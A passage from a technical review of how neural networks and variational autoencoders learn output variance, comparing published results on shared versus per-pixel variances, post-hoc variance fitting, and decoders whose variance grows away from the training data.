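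1. Train a network to predict only the mean, and freeze it.
2. Run held-out data through it and record the internal representation at each of several layers.
3. For each layer, fit a linear function of the representation, followed by a function that keeps the output positive, to predict the variance.
4. Average the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean.

They use several layers because the last one may have discarded information that the variance depends on. If the mean depends on only one input and the noise on only another, training a network to predict the mean does nothing to preserve information about the second input. Stirn and colleagues' method of separating the gradients has the same weakness.

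Jordahn and colleagues compared the methods on ten properties of small molecules from the QM9 dataset, on people's ages in face photographs (UTKFace), and on two tables of data, California Housing and Year. They gave the other methods the same held-out data, to rescale all their variances by one constant. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on test data for five of the thirteen targets, where lower is better:

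| Method | QM9, energy U₀ | QM9, polarisability | UTKFace | California Housing | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian, not rescaled | 28.5 | 127 | 27.4 | 0.68 | 3.43 |
| Ordinary Gaussian | −2.93 | −1.36 | 3.37 | 0.55 | 3.38 |
| Natural parametrisation | −2.98 | −1.29 | 3.41 | 0.60 | 3.38 |
| Reweighted loss | −2.86 | −1.40 | 3.32 | 0.43 | 3.35 |
| Separated gradients | −2.32 | −0.67 | 3.60 | 0.49 | 3.38 |
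| Variance fitted afterwards | −3.46 | −1.04 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 3.36 |

The first two rows are direct evidence of shrinkage. On UTKFace, multiplying every variance by one constant reduced the loss from 27.4 to 3.37, far more than switching between methods did. The correction had little effect on the two tabular datasets, probably because training stopped before the network could fit every point. In many cases the variances were nearly zero but still ranked the predictions correctly.

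Fitting the variance after the mean gave the best likelihood on ten of the thirteen targets. On one QM9 energy, 200 held-out molecules were enough for it to beat the other methods. It also worked on two large chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, for which training a variance from scratch would have taken too much compute. It improved the negative log-likelihood from 0.29 with one shared variance to −1.36 for one model, and from −0.35 to −1.94 for the other.

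Jordahn and colleagues did not observe inflation in their experiments. When they trained until the mean converged, the ordinary Gaussian loss gave about the same accuracy as squared error. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the validation likelihood was best, which is too early for the mean to converge if the variance is shrinking. This could explain some of the earlier results, but not the sine curve, which the network still failed to fit after ten million updates. Inflation therefore does occur, but not always. Comparing the results with those of a mean-only network trained on the same data is a simple way to check for it.

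None of the methods produced a variance that reliably identified unfamiliar inputs. Jordahn and colleagues tested how well the variance distinguished QM9 molecules from those in another dataset, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the energy U₀, the variance fitted afterwards scored 0.71 and the ordinary Gaussian scored 0.91. For another property, the scores were 0.89 and 0.70. The method with the better likelihood on familiar molecules was therefore not always better at recognising unfamiliar ones.

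These experiments did not include VAEs. To apply the same procedure to a VAE, one would freeze the trained model, encode held-out images, and fit the variance to the decoder's errors on them. This would correct the decoder's variance estimate, but training the VAE would still require some value of σ² to balance the reconstruction term against the KL term.

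## Image models with one shared variance and with one per pixel

In 2021, Rybkin and colleagues compared ways of learning the decoder variance on photographs and videos. Learning one variance for the whole image produced far better images than using a variance network, although the variance network often had the higher likelihood.

### Three ways to learn the variance

Their per-pixel decoder outputs λ = log σ for every pixel and colour channel. Without limits, its training often diverged quickly, because the network became almost certain of some pixels. They therefore replaced λ with

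−6 + log(1 + exp(λ + 6))

The formula returns λ almost unchanged when λ is well above −6, and just over −6 when λ is far below it. The standard deviation therefore stays above e⁻⁶ = 0.0025, or about 0.6 of a grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1. This soft limit weakens the gradient below −6, where a hard cut-off would remove it. A matching formula limits λ from above.

The second decoder has one shared σ², which gradient descent learns along with the network weights. The variance needed no limits, but the results depended on the learning rate. A small rate often gave a better final model but slowed training, because the likelihood is very poor until the variance approaches the right value.

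The third decoder has no variance parameter. The training code sets σ² to the mean squared error of the current batch, which is the best shared variance for those images. The gradient for the mean is the same whether the code treats σ² as a constant or differentiates through it.

A single batch gives a good estimate of the error on the whole dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, estimating σ from one batch of 128 images gave a standard error of 2% of σ, which lowers the log-likelihood by only about one nat per image of 2,352 values. Computing the variance and the likelihood from the same batch also biases the likelihood slightly, so at test time Rybkin and colleagues use a running average of the variance over the training data.

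The same code can also compute a separate variance for each image. Rybkin and colleagues say this gives significantly higher visual quality, but it had a better FID than the batch-computed variance in only three of their seven comparisons. They report no likelihood for it. Computing the variance from a test image's own error uses the image the model is supposed to predict, so a fair score would need an extra penalty.

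### One training run against a search over β

The first experiment asked whether a learned variance could replace the usual search over the KL weight β. Rybkin and colleagues trained a small convolutional VAE with 20 latent dimensions on SVHN for 10 epochs. The table gives the ELBO, which is their bound on −log p with the sign reversed, so higher is better:

| Model | Implied σ² | ELBO | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
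| β = 0.001 | 0.0005 | −21 | 44.5 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.005 | 3,186 | 27.93 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,223 | 28.3 |
| β = 1 | 0.5 | −1,381 | 70.4 |
| β = 10 | 5 | −4,056 | 219.3 |
| Learned shared variance | 0.003 | 3,333 | 22.25 |

A single run learned a variance corresponding to β = 0.006, close to the best value in the sweep. The implied variances follow the paper's relation σ² = β/2, which fits the reported scores but does not match the printed loss. For example, β = 10 gives σ² = 5, for which the logarithmic part alone is −4,054 nats.

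The advantage over hand tuning is less certain than it appears in the table. The tested values of β are a factor of ten apart, so a finer search might have come closer to the learned model. The learned model's scores are also inconsistent within the paper. The main comparison gives an ELBO of 3,349 and an FID of 22.25 for the variance learned by gradient descent, and 3,333 and 27.25 for the batch-computed one, but the sweep combines the ELBO of one run with the FID of the other. If the sweep should have used the batch-computed run, the learned model's FID was only 0.7 better than that of the best β.

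The same small network gave mixed results on other datasets. On CelebA, the hand-tuned β gave an FID of 58.7, compared with 61.3 for the batch-computed variance and 73.3 for the one learned by gradient descent. Hand tuning was also better on Frey Faces, but on CIFAR-10 the batch-computed variance was clearly better, with an FID of 80.9 against 117.9 for hand tuning. Learning the variance is therefore useful mainly because it avoids the search for β, with little or no loss of image quality on most of these datasets.

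### Higher likelihood with worse images

For CelebA and CIFAR-10, the main comparison used a larger VAE with 15 layers of latent variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The SVHN results come from the small network:

| Decoder | CelebA ELBO | CelebA FID | SVHN ELBO | SVHN FID | CIFAR-10 ELBO | CIFAR-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² fixed at 1 | −7,173 | 186.5 | −2,184 | 112.5 | −7,186 | 293.7 |
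| β tuned by hand | 2,713 | 61.6 | 3,186 | 27.9 | 331 | 103.0 |
| Shared, learned by gradient | 6,374 | 60.7 | 3,349 | 22.3 | 5,435 | 116.1 |
| Shared, computed per batch | 8,446 | 60.3 | 3,333 | 27.3 | 5,677 | 101.4 |
| Per-pixel | 7,814 | 159.3 | 3,592 | 114.7 | 7,222 | 131.0 |
| Student-t | 8,401 | 71.1 | 3,659 | 70.4 | 7,419 | 123.6 |

The decoder with the higher ELBO often generates worse images. On CelebA, the per-pixel variance had an ELBO 1,440 nats higher than the shared variance learned by gradient descent, but its FID was worse, at 159.3 instead of 60.7. On SVHN, the per-pixel variance had an ELBO 5,776 nats higher than a variance fixed at 1, but its images were slightly worse.

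On CelebA, the batch-computed shared variance beat the per-pixel variance on both ELBO and FID, which complicates this comparison. A variance network can output the same value for every pixel, so its best possible ELBO should be at least as high as that of a shared variance. The per-pixel model's deficit of 632 nats must therefore come from training. The two shared-variance runs on CelebA, one batch-computed and one learned by gradient descent, also differ by 2,072 nats with almost the same FID. If their reconstructions were equally good, the learned variance would have to be nearly ten times too large to explain that gap. SVHN and CIFAR-10 are the clearest cases of higher likelihood with worse images, because the per-pixel variance had a better ELBO there than both shared versions.

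### Easy pixels and unfamiliar codes

Rybkin and colleagues suggest that a per-pixel variance encourages the model to concentrate on pixels it can predict well. The Gaussian log-density supports this. Suppose the typical error at a background pixel falls from two grey levels to one, and its variance falls to match. The log-density rises by log 2 = 0.69 nats, the same as when the error at another pixel falls from 60 levels to 30, although only the second change is easy to see. With a shared σ of 20 levels, the first improvement would add 0.004 nats and the second 3.4.

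To test the effect of flexibility, they trained a series of models on MNIST, ranging from one variance for the whole image to one for every pixel. Image quality fell as the number of variances grew. They also measured the marginal KL, which is how far the distribution of codes over the whole dataset diverges from the prior. The average KL term is the sum of the marginal KL and the information that the codes carry about individual images.

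The mismatch rose to as much as 4 nats. If the codes simply occupied one part of the prior, then at 4 nats only about one random draw in 55 would land there, and the decoder would have had little or no training on the other 54.

This suggests another reason for the poor images. Tiny variances on easy pixels give errors there more weight, so the encoder stores more information and its codes move away from the prior. Lowering β on SVHN had the same effect. The codes first became more informative, and then their mismatch with the prior rose steeply. The learned shared variance ended up close to the point where that steep rise began.

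The MNIST test does not distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict worse samples as the number of variances grows. Fitting a second model to the codes and sampling codes from it, as Dai and Wipf did, would help distinguish them, because it would remove the mismatch without changing the decoder. MNIST is also an extreme case, since some of its pixels have the same value in every image.

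The Student-t results suggest that per-pixel scales do not by themselves cause poor images. Takahashi and colleagues' Student-t decoder also sets a separate scale for each output, yet its FID on CelebA was 71.1, less than half that of the per-pixel Gaussian. However, Stirn and Knowles got unrecognisable images from a Student-t decoder on Fashion-MNIST, so heavy tails do not reliably fix the problem.

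### Adding per-pixel variances after a shared one

Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Reconstruction Quality and Regularisation in Evidence Lower Bound for Variational Autoencoders*, had already tried to combine the stability of a shared variance with the detail of a per-pixel one. When they trained a variance network from the start, it often got stuck at very small variances. They therefore trained in two stages:

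1. Learn the networks and one shared σ² together, starting from σ = 1.
2. Freeze that σ², add a variance network, and continue training. Each pixel's variance is the network's output plus half the frozen σ².

The second step sets a minimum variance for every pixel based on how well the model reconstructs the data, so nobody has to choose the minimum by hand.

They also fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training codes and generated images from codes drawn from it instead of from the prior. This improved FID for every method they tried. With mixture sampling wherever a method allowed it, learning the variance gave an FID of 8.9 on MNIST, compared with 74.9 for σ² fixed at 0.5. On CelebA, FID fell much less, from 78.4 to 74.7. In a separate comparison with a range of fixed variances on MNIST, the learned variance had the highest ELBO, but its FID was only among the lowest.

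Lin and colleagues do not report separate FIDs for shared and per-pixel variances, so their results do not show whether the second stage avoids the poor images that Rybkin and colleagues found. They do compare test likelihoods on MNIST, reporting 1,307 nats with the shared variance and 6,037 with per-pixel variances. The higher score does not fit the method they describe, which keeps each pixel's variance at or above half the shared variance. Halving every variance can add at most 272 nats, and removing all the remaining squared error can add about 392 more, so the score should not exceed roughly 2,000. The Fashion-MNIST scores, 1,145 and 5,708, have the same problem.

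More recent experiments by Shao and colleagues also show a large gain in likelihood from per-pixel variances. They measure likelihood in bits per pixel, where lower is better and giving all 256 grey levels equal probability would score 8. On MNIST, a VAE with σ² fixed at 0.01 scored 6.72, and one with a learned per-pixel variance scored 1.95. Their new gradient method reduced this further, to 1.83.

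The comparison also changes the decoder from linear to nonlinear, so the variance does not explain the whole gain, but it must explain much of it. With σ² = 0.01, the smallest value tried, even a perfect reconstruction with a KL term of zero scores 6.0 bits per pixel. Replacing 0.01 with the best shared variance for the same linear model would lower the score by only about 0.25 bits. A variance network can lower it far more on the black pixels that make up most of an MNIST image. With the small amount of noise that Shao and colleagues add to the pixels, a well-fitted Gaussian scores about 0.25 bits on a pixel that is always black, compared with at least 6 when σ² = 0.01.

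Rybkin and colleagues warn about this kind of gain, because predicting black pixels more exactly does not make a digit look better. Shao and colleagues measured likelihood and squared error but did not evaluate generated images.

### Choosing β and the variance separately

Rybkin and colleagues conclude that a learned variance makes β unnecessary. Kim and Lee tested this in 2024 by computing the best variance during training while also multiplying the KL term by β. At β = 10, storing another nat of information in the code improves the objective only if it adds more than ten nats to the reconstruction term.

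They trained shallow convolutional networks five times at each setting. For comparison, they also trained ordinary β-VAEs with a fixed variance:

| β | CelebA FID, fixed variance | CelebA FID, learned variance | CelebA test ELBO, learned variance | MNIST FID, learned variance | MNIST test ELBO, learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 151.7 | 130.2 | 12,996 | 75.5 | 850 |
| 1 | 126.4 | 90.8 | 14,384 | 59.2 | 887 |
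| 10 | 149.4 | 73.7 | 13,205 | 38.4 | 662 |
| 100 | 235.8 | 106.2 | 7,668 | 332.8 | −15 |

β = 1 gave the best likelihood on both datasets, as the theory predicts, but β = 10 gave the best images. This is direct evidence against the claim that β = 1 always gives the best samples once the variance is learned. The larger β presumably helped by keeping the codes closer to the prior, which would fit the marginal KL results. At β = 100 on MNIST, the images were useless.

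The same experiments support Rybkin and colleagues' more basic claim that the variance should be learned. At β = 1, the learned variance gave better images than any of the fixed-variance models on either dataset. A sensible procedure is therefore to learn the variance first, then try a few values of β above 1 if image quality matters more than likelihood. Kim and Lee did not test this procedure on large models such as the autoencoders in latent diffusion systems.

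A learned variance may also be the wrong choice when the aim is to recover the factors that generated the data, such as the position and size of an object. In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) prove that when the code has as many dimensions as the data and the encoder is the best possible one, the ELBO approaches the log-likelihood minus a penalty as σ² goes to zero. The penalty is zero when different latent dimensions move the output in perpendicular directions, a property that rules out some wrong solutions for the factors.

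In their experiments on three-dimensional synthetic data, the recovered factors matched the true ones better as they lowered the fixed variance, and the smallest value they tried, 0.00001, worked best. They report that learning the variance gave worse results, especially for recovering the factors, but give no numbers.

A theorem by Reizinger and colleagues suggests a reason. When the code has as many dimensions as the data, the ELBO approaches a finite limit as σ² shrinks, so its value is nearly the same at a variance of 0.001 as at 0.00001. Training could therefore leave a learned variance well above the value that best separates the factors. Reizinger and colleagues instead point to harder optimisation and sensitivity to the learning rate.

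They defend their fixed value by noting that the trained models' squared error implies a best variance of about 0.000004, which is of the same order. This check is weak because they measured the error without the encoder's noise, which the formula for the best variance includes. A tiny variance was also not always necessary. On computer-generated images of simple shapes, with σ² fixed at 1, their best model recovered position, size and colour with correlations between 0.93 and 0.996.

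### What "calibrated" means here

Rybkin and colleagues call decoders with a learned variance "calibrated". They define the term in the usual statistical sense, that predicted probabilities should match observed frequencies. For a Gaussian decoder, about 68% of pixels should then fall within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. They did not measure this percentage, and their evidence consists of likelihoods, FIDs and measurements of the information in the codes.

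A shared variance can have the best possible value and still fail the 68% test. In the earlier example of an image that is half background and half strokes, the typical errors are 0.01 and 0.14, and the best shared σ is 0.1. If the errors are Gaussian, nearly all the background pixels fall within one σ of the prediction, but only about 52% of the stroke pixels do. The average over the image is 76%. Per-pixel variances could correct both halves, and Rybkin and colleagues acknowledge that complex data will require variances this detailed. They regard the poor images from per-pixel variances as a shortcoming of current methods.

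Lin and colleagues come closer to examining the variance itself by plotting it as a map over the image. For a reconstructed zero, it was high at the top, where the stroke starts and ends and handwriting varies most. For generated faces, it was high around the eyes, the mouth, the edges of the hair and the background. They suggest using such maps in safety-critical applications, but show them only for the models' own samples and for reconstructions of images from the datasets the models were trained on.

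Neither group tested the variance on images from a different source than the training data. On such images, a shared variance cannot change, and the training objective does not control a per-pixel variance.

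## A map of handwritten digits on which variance is smallest far from the data

If a VAE's code is two-dimensional, one can plot the decoder variance at every code on a plane, including codes that no training image produces. Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022) did this for MNIST in *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*. They trained a VAE with a variance network, marked the codes of the digits on the plane, and coloured the plane by the variance of the decoded images.

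Within a decoded image, the variance looked sensible because it was high along the edges of the pen strokes, where a slight shift of the pen turns a black pixel white. A pixel that is black in half of the images with nearly the same code and white in the other half has the maximum variance of 0.25. Stirn and colleagues found the same pattern on clean digits.

The decoder predicted its smallest variances in parts of the plane far from the codes of any digits, so someone who treated high variance as a warning would have trusted the model most where it had no data. Miani and colleagues also argue that these small variances lower the likelihood, which is puzzling because training is supposed to raise it.

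### Why the likelihood favours a large variance there

In an appendix, they base their argument on viewing a VAE as an infinite mixture of Gaussians weighted by the prior. The decoder cannot change these weights, so it cannot remove the components at codes far from the data. If such a component is narrow and its mean resembles no digit, it places its share of the probability on images that never occur. Widening it moves some of that probability to where the data are. Components close to the data should instead become narrow.

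Miani and colleagues illustrate this with a small mixture in which they fix the means and weights and optimise only the variances. The components far from the data widen, and the one close to the data narrows. They conclude that a Gaussian VAE should do the same, and note that in practice it does not.

A real decoder can also move the mean, an option the toy mixture leaves out. A code far from the data on the latent plane can still decode to a mean that resembles a digit, and a small variance may then suit it well.

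### How little a wide component adds

Miani and colleagues do not calculate how much likelihood the wide components would add, but an example with one data point in one dimension shows that it is very little. Suppose the data point is at 0. A near component has mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 and weight 0.9. A far component has mean 3 and weight 0.1.

| Standard deviation of the far component | Its density at the data point | Nats it adds to the log-likelihood |
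|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000000003 |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0807 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 0.0381 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0001 |

The best standard deviation is 3, the distance from the far mean to the data point. The formula σ² = S/D gives the same value, since the squared error S is 9 and there is one output. The paper's statement that the variance should be "as large as possible" far from the data is too strong, because an extremely wide component spreads its probability too thinly to help.

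Even at its best width, the far component adds only about 0.002 nats. If the data are spread around 0 as the near component predicts, the average gain is about 0.007 nats, which is still small because the far component helps mainly with rare points in the tails. Moving the far component's mean to 0 and narrowing it to 0.1 would add about 0.105 nats at the data point, almost fifty times the gain from widening it.

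In 784 dimensions the gain disappears. Suppose the near component's mean differs from a digit by 0.1 per pixel and its standard deviation is 0.1, while the far component's mean differs by 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.3, the value that maximizes its density at the digit. A difference of 0.3 is not extreme, since the average variance of an MNIST pixel is 0.067 and two randomly chosen digits therefore differ by about 0.37 per pixel. The squared-error part of the log-density is −392 nats for both components, but the far component's larger standard deviation makes its density at the digit smaller by a factor of 3⁷⁸⁴. Its relative contribution is therefore about 10⁻³⁷⁴, and the weights of 0.1 and 0.9 reduce it by roughly another factor of ten.

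The gradient is just as small, because the derivative of log p(x) with respect to a component's log σ² is ½(S/σ² − D) multiplied by that component's share of the density at x. Even if a computer could evaluate the likelihood exactly, a share of 10⁻³⁷⁵ would round to zero in standard double-precision arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

A bad starting width can remove the gradient in one dimension too. If the far component starts with a standard deviation of 0.1, its share of the density at the data point is about 10⁻¹⁹⁶. Training can widen the toy mixture's far components only if they start wide enough, or close enough to the data, to receive a usable gradient.

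The weight of 0.1 is also high. In two dimensions, only 1.1% of the prior's probability lies more than 3 units from the origin, and 0.03% more than 4 units away. The outer part of the map therefore has almost no weight in the likelihood, whatever the decoder outputs there.

### Why the ELBO gives no more help

Training uses the ELBO rather than the exact likelihood. In the ELBO, the decoder variance appears only in the reconstruction term, which is evaluated only at codes drawn from the encoder. The gradient for the variance at a given code is therefore proportional to how often the encoder produces codes there, so the ELBO gives no stronger a signal than the exact likelihood would.

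With a perfect encoder, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood and has the same gradient for the decoder. Such an encoder would produce codes from the far component in proportion to that component's share of the density, which is about 10⁻³⁷⁵ in the 784-dimensional example.

A real encoder outputs a Gaussian for each image, and training draws a finite number of codes from it. Miani and colleagues kept 5,000 of the 60,000 training images for validation. With one code per image, 100 passes over the other 55,000 would draw 5.5 million codes. In two dimensions, the most extreme code would typically lie about 5.6 standard deviations from the mean of its encoder distribution. A region farther than that from the mean for every training image would add no term to the loss.

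The encoder also gains nothing by placing codes in such regions. In the 784-dimensional example, the log-density of a digit is 861 nats lower under the far component than under the near one, so placing one code in a thousand there would lower the reconstruction term by 0.86 nats.

The variance in an empty region can still change during training, because the same network weights determine the variance everywhere. An update that improves the fit at the digits' codes also changes the output in empty regions, where there is no training error to correct it. Two networks could predict variances of 0.0001 and 100 at the same empty code and have the same training loss. They could also have the same ELBO on held-out digits, since the encoder normally places those digits near the training codes.

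### Gaps between the digits are not completely empty

The space between two groups of digits is a less extreme case than the outer edge of the plane. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) compares the prior with the density of encoded digits on a two-dimensional MNIST map, and finds regions that are likely under the prior but have few encoded digits. It also solves a simplified model with two equally common images and a one-dimensional code. The codes form two groups, and samples from the prior fall in the gap between them much more often than samples from the encoder do. But the tails of the encoder's distributions reach into the gap, so training still samples it, though sparsely.

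His formulas show how much this depends on the KL weight. Suppose the two images have 784 pixels and differ by a total squared error of 80, with σ² fixed at 0.01. Define the gap as the codes for which neither image has a probability above 0.9. At the best encoder settings, the approximate results are:

| KL weight | Prior draws in the gap | Encoder's codes in the gap | Expected number among 5.5 million codes |
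|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.005% | 250 |
| 0.001 | 2.7% | 0.000003% | 0.1 |

With the ordinary KL weight, the decoder gets a few hundred training examples from the gap. With a weight of 0.001 it probably gets none, although almost 3% of draws from the prior still fall there. The lower weight makes each encoder distribution narrower but does not move the two groups closer together. Kalinin shows that, for an ideally trained VAE, the codes as a whole have the same spread as the prior, whatever the KL weight.

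Where the gap does contain examples, the best variance is larger. A code at the centre of the gap could have come from either image, so the best mean is the average of the two. Each image then has a squared error of 20, or 0.026 per pixel, so the best variance at that code is 0.026 instead of 0.01. A variance network can therefore learn a larger variance between groups that overlap slightly. This is still noise uncertainty given the code, because it comes from two known images that the code does not distinguish.

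### What the network does without a signal

The variance in an empty region depends on the network's design and the weights it learned. Miani and colleagues list tanh units for their networks with two-dimensional codes. Far from the origin, the output of a tanh unit approaches 1 or −1, so the predicted variance levels off along each direction, at a value that can be high in one direction and low in another. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, eventually becomes linear along each direction. If it predicts log σ², the variance then grows or shrinks exponentially with distance, unless the slope is zero.

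Miani and colleagues note that the variance is usually small near the training data if the mean fits well. Extrapolation starts from these small values, so a small variance far from the data is unsurprising. However, *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) had already shown that this does not always happen. It plotted the output of a standard variance network for two-dimensional data with a two-dimensional code, and the variance in regions without data was sometimes high and sometimes low.

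Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, found a similar pattern on artificial data. They mapped points from two interlocking half-moons into four dimensions, using functions that a small network has difficulty learning, so the network had to use its variance to account for errors in the mean. A standard VAE learned a low variance where the data were and an arbitrary one elsewhere. They attribute the poor quality of its samples partly to this arbitrary variance.

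Detlefsen and colleagues also give an argument about regression that leads to the same conclusion. The local log-likelihood at an input is a weighted sum of the data points' log-densities, with more weight on nearby points. Far from all the data, every weight is close to zero, so the local log-likelihood is close to zero whatever the output. They interpret this as a reason to want a large variance there. That is a reasonable requirement for a useful model, but it does not follow from the local log-likelihood, which is just as close to zero for a small variance.

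### How much one map can establish

The MNIST map shows one model trained on one dataset, and Miani and colleagues do not report how often the variance is lowest far from the data when training is repeated. The map also shows a single variance for each decoded image, which depends on what the image contains. If the images decoded far from the data have fewer stroke edges, their overall variance could be lower for that reason alone.

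The training settings are not entirely clear either. According to the appendix, the paper's VAE baselines used a KL weight of 0.001 and had two encoders and two decoders, which would fit separate networks for means and variances. The appendix also gives squared error as the reconstruction loss for all models. But squared error alone gives a variance network no gradient, and the map's variance network had learned to mark stroke edges, so its training must have included some other loss.

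If the KL weight of 0.001 applies to the map, the encoder's noise was unusually small. For the same decoder, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.001 divides the noise variance in a well-used dimension by about 1,000 and the standard deviation by about 32. The variance network would then have trained on a smaller part of the plane than in an ordinary VAE. The reasoning about empty regions applies at any weight, but the regions would probably be smaller at a weight of 1.

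The two-dimensional code, by contrast, probably understates the problem in larger models. Suppose each of 60,000 training images has an encoder distribution a tenth as wide as the prior in every dimension. In two dimensions, each distribution covers about a hundredth of the prior's area, so together they could cover it 600 times over. In 20 dimensions that all carry information, each covers about 10⁻²⁰ of the prior's volume, and together they cover less than a trillionth of it. Most codes drawn from the prior would then lie outside the regions where the variance network was trained, although it may still extrapolate well over short distances.

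### Adding a loss at empty codes

If a missing signal is the cause, supplying one should change the map. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) tested this in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*. They started from the decoder of Stirn and Knowles, which uses a KL penalty to keep the predicted precision close to a fixed prior. The penalty alone doesn't control the variance far from the data, because training evaluates it only at training inputs. In a regression test without extra points, the variance levelled off at an arbitrary constant outside the data.

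For a VAE, they proceed as follows:

1. Train the encoder and the decoder mean until they converge.
2. Start from the codes of training images and move them, in at most ten steps, to where the encoder rarely produces codes.
3. Train the variance network on the real data, with an additional penalty at the moved codes if its output there departs from the prior.

The moved codes have no images attached, so they affect the variance but not the mean. They also don't have to fill the whole latent space. In the regression test, points close to the edge of the data were enough to bring the variance to the intended level farther out.

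On a two-dimensional map, the resulting decoder had a more regular variance than an ordinary Gaussian VAE and reached the intended level away from the encoded images. The extra step added about 26% to the training time. On test images, the log-likelihood rose from 2,216 to 2,350 nats on Fashion-MNIST but fell from 4,305 to 4,133 on SVHN and from 2,931 to 2,669 on CIFAR-10. Segonne and colleagues attribute the decreases to their use of one prior for all pixels and colour channels. The comparison also changes the decoder from a Gaussian to a Student-t, so the added codes may not be the only cause of these differences.

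The variance at the empty codes is now predictable, but the data still do not determine it. It follows from the prior, which Segonne and colleagues chose with a grid search on the image datasets.

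## Decoders built so that variance grows with distance from the data

A variance network gets no training signal at codes far from the data, so its output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate. *Latent Space Oddity*, by Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, plots this arbitrary behaviour and proposes a decoder that computes the precision, 1/σ², as a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training codes, plus a small constant. Far from the codes only the constant remains, so the variance rises towards a maximum.

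### A precision made of bumps

For output i, the precision at a code z is

1/σᵢ²(z) = Σₖ wᵢₖ exp(−ρₖ‖z − cₖ‖²) + ζ

The points cₖ are the centres, the positive weight wᵢₖ is the height of bump k for that output, and ρₖ is its decay rate. A function of this form is a radial basis function network. With one centre, a weight of 100, a decay rate of 1 and ζ = 0.01, it gives:

| Distance from the centre | Precision | Standard deviation σ |
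|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 10 |

With several centres the bumps add up. If a second identical centre lies four units from the first, σ is 0.52 halfway between them, so the variance also rises in the gap between two groups of codes.

Training takes four steps:

1. Train the encoder and the decoder mean with a constant variance.
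2. Encode the training data and group the codes with k-means, a standard clustering method. The cluster centres become the cₖ. Most of the experiments used 64.
3. Set each decay rate to 1/(2(a·dₖ)²), where dₖ is the average distance of the cluster's codes from their centre and a is a number chosen by hand.
4. Fit the weights to the data with everything else frozen, keeping them positive so that the precision cannot become negative.

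Only the last step learns the variance from reconstruction errors, and only near the codes. The constant ζ sets the maximum σ, which is an assumption because the data barely constrain it. In the example, lowering ζ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the maximum σ from 10 to 100 but changes the log-density at the centre by only about 0.00005 nats per output. A σ of 10 also could not be a literal prediction for pixels between 0 and 1, whose standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5.

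The modeller also chooses a, which sets how quickly the variance approaches the ceiling. At four times the average distance of a cluster's points from its centre, and before the ceiling takes effect, the variance is 7.4 times its value at the centre if a = 2 and about 3,000 times if a = 1. Arvanitidis and colleagues used both settings, in different experiments.

### Distances and shortest paths

Their main purpose was to measure distances between codes. A straight line between two codes can cross a region without data, and its length has no physical meaning. They instead measure how far the decoder's output moves along a path. The output is the mean plus σ times random noise, so for a small step in latent space the expected squared movement is

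‖change in μ‖² + ‖change in σ‖²

where σ is the list of standard deviations for all the outputs. The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path under this measure.

The distance formula depends on changes in σ rather than its level, although Arvanitidis and colleagues describe distances as large wherever the variance is large. In the one-centre example, σ climbs steeply between distances 2 and 4 and is flat beyond that, which creates what they call a wall around the data. If all 784 pixels of an image follow the example, a path from the centre to the plateau has length at least 28 × 9.9, or 277. Two randomly chosen MNIST digits are only about 10 apart, so the shortest path between them would stay inside the wall.

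The length added to a path that leaves the data depends on ζ. With ζ = 4, the decoder's maximum standard deviation equals the largest that pixels between 0 and 1 can have, and moving from the data to where the decoder reaches that maximum adds only about 11. Leaving the data and returning would then add roughly twice the distance between two digits.

To test the distances, Arvanitidis and colleagues trained a VAE on each of three sets of MNIST digits and clustered the codes with k-means. The table gives the F-measure, a score of how well the clusters match the true digits:

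| Digits | Straight-line distance | Distance along the decoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

Images decoded along the shortest paths also changed more smoothly from a 0 to a 1, and random walks stayed near the data for much longer. The clustering test does not isolate the effect of the new variance, because the distance also includes changes in the mean. Repeating the test with the same distance under an ordinary variance network would have shown how much the bumps add.

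Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025) used the method as a baseline in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, testing it on a toy cloud of points in three dimensions. Fitting the variance took 21 seconds and computing the paths took 45. A later variant, which switches to a large variance based on distance from the nearest cluster centre, was faster, but its path left the data and the optimisation did not converge. Their own method learns a projection onto the surface where the codes lie and forces paths to stay close to it. Learning the projection took about 12 minutes. They object that a high variance only discourages paths from leaving the data, and that the approach requires a VAE whose decoder variance is not fixed.

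Computation is a further obstacle for larger decoders, because measuring a path requires the decoder's derivatives along it. Blanchard and Allassonnière (2026), in *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration*, describe the same two-stage training but could not fit the path computations into memory. They mostly used distances that take less computation, in which the bumps directly determine the weight given to movement. That weight is roughly the inverse of a sum of bumps plus a constant, so every step far from the codes has a high weight, not just the climb at the edge. They set the widths of the bumps with rules of thumb that build on those of Arvanitidis and colleagues, and acknowledge that their rules need further study.

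### Comparison with an ordinary variance network

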